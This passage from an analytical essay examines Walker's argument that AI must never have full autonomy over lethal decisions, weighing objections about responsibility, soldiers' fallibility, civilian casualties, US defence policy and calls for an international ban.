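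Finally, Walker argues that taking a life is an enormous psychological burden, which soldiers need to feel to stay humane and which a machine cannot feel. He mentions unnamed studies in which drone operators suffered moral injury, the lasting distress of people who believe they have done something wrong. He concludes that AI must never have "full autonomy over the decision to kill", and calls this standard nonnegotiable.

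### Where he draws the line

Suppose an American unit is looking for a truck that launches rockets. An AI system searches hours of drone video, finds a truck that matches, estimates that no civilians are nearby, and recommends a strike. An officer looks at the video, agrees that the truck is a launcher, and gives the order to fire. Walker would allow all of this, even though the AI did most of the work of finding and assessing the target.

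Now suppose the unit has set the system to fire by itself whenever its confidence reaches 95 per cent. It destroys the same truck with the same missile and kills the same crew. Walker forbids this strike, even though a person chose the threshold, because no person made a decision about these particular men.

Walker's rule is less clear when the officer is busy. If the system sends the officer 40 targets in ten minutes, he has 15 seconds for each and may simply approve them all. A human has then authorised every death, as Walker requires, but the officer has hardly recognised anyone as a person and may not feel much of a burden. Approval alone therefore doesn't satisfy Walker's reasons for wanting human authorisation. Walker says that AI should augment human judgment, which suggests he would want the officer to have time to use his judgment, but he doesn't say how much time or information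 that takes.

A weapon can also act alone after a person has chosen its target. An operator might send a drone towards a tank, and the drone might steer itself for the last kilometre because the enemy is jamming its radio. Walker could probably accept that, since a person decided whom to attack. It would be different if the drone lost the tank and looked for another one.

### How well does the argument hold up?

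Walker says that letting a machine authorise a strike changes who is responsible, and that the answer "should not be machines". This claim needs some revision, because according to the 2019 statement, which fits his own view of human agency, a machine cannot be responsible for anything. The responsibility would have to stay with the people who built the weapon and deployed it. Armies already use landmines, which kill without anyone authorising each death, and it makes sense to blame whoever laid them.

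In comments published by the Catholic University of America, a theologian puts the point better, saying that weapons without meaningful human oversight diffuse or even eliminate moral accountability. If an autonomous drone attacks a wedding, the commander can blame the software, the programmers can blame the commander for using the drone in the wrong place, and perhaps none of them expected the attack. Walker could adopt this version without suggesting that guilt passes to a machine. The theologian also goes further than Walker, doubting that an attack by an autonomous swarm is properly "war", since the Catholic tradition understands war as a human activity.

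A different objection to Walker's account of the humane soldier is that real soldiers are often frightened, angry or biased. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics compare these weapons with an idealised soldier who sees clearly and reasons well. He denied that being killed by a real soldier is more dignified than being killed by an autonomous weapon. Catholic Review reports a similar argument from supporters of the weapons, who think they might prevent another My Lai, the 1968 massacre in which American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers despite being capable of feeling the weight of killing.

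Walker can answer part of this. He does not claim that soldiers always behave well, and a court can at least try a man who murders villagers. But he claims that the burden of killing keeps soldiers humane, and his evidence is weak. Killing people hurt the drone operators he mentions, but that does not show that the harm led them to kill fewer people or choose their targets more carefully. He says himself that they dehumanised their enemies, even though a human pulled every trigger.

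Walker's essay does not deal with civilian deaths, and the word "civilian" never appears in it. Catholic Review sets out the case that autonomous weapons could be more precise, kill fewer non-combatants and perhaps end a war sooner. Protecting non-combatants is central to the just war tradition, and the signers of the 2019 statement mentioned it as a possible benefit of AI. If careful tests showed that an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as human soldiers did, Walker would have to accept the extra deaths or give up his rule. His word "nonnegotiable" suggests that he would keep the rule, and he owes readers an explanation of why those extra deaths would be justified.

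Catholic Review answers that Anthropic's refusal suggests the company doubts whether the weapons can achieve such goals reliably. That is a good reason for caution now, but it would disappear if the technology became good enough. Walker's objection would still apply, because he thinks even a perfectly accurate machine would be the wrong thing to make the decision. But his position would be harder to defend than one based on reliability if the machines turned out to save lives.

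Walker's rule does not apply to a ship's automatic gun that shoots down an incoming missile, because this does not involve a decision to kill anyone. But if an enemy sends autonomous weapons against American soldiers, and the only effective response is to attack the enemy's crews faster than an officer can approve each shot, insisting on approval could get those soldiers killed. Walker knows that milliseconds matter, and he would still insist on approval. He does not discuss what the United States should do if its opponents refuse to follow the same rule.

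Walker also makes human control of weapons sound more settled than it was. He wrote that drones "currently rely on human-activated triggers", but *New Scientist* had reported in October 2023, citing their developer, that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking targets without human help. He also calls for humans to authorise deadly force and described this as the US military's stated policy, but his rule is stricter than that policy. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and lets the department approve weapons that choose their own targets.

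Walker wants the United States to reinforce its commitment against "AI-activated killing", but he says little about how to enforce it. He proposes no law or treaty and mostly relies on AI companies to insist on human control. One company's refusal will not achieve much if the Pentagon can buy from another, and the blog Catholic Moral Theology describes the Pentagon's plans to integrate Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI. The blog also says that the United States voted against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025. The Holy See called for a permanent ban on these weapons in 2024. Walker agrees with the Vatican that no machine should choose to take a human life, but he has not said whether he supports the ban.

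### Since the essay

Walker returned to technology in June 2026 with a column about gene editing, *Let the little children, regardless of genes, come to Jesus* (Walker, 2026). He asked readers to imagine learning that their unborn child was likely to be blind and that a doctor could edit out the genes responsible. According to the Colson Center, he placed the technology in "a morally gray zone" because it could be used for treatment or for enhancement. As with AI in war, he was separating acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The line between therapy and enhancement may be harder to maintain than the one he drew for weapons, since parents and doctors can disagree about what counts as a disease.

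Walker's published essays and columns contain no statement on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), the risk of human extinction from AI, or a pause in AI development. EPPC lists 12 of his articles from January to early May 2026, and only the essay on war is about AI. He may have discussed these subjects on *The Bully Pulpit*, a weekly podcast he co-hosts.
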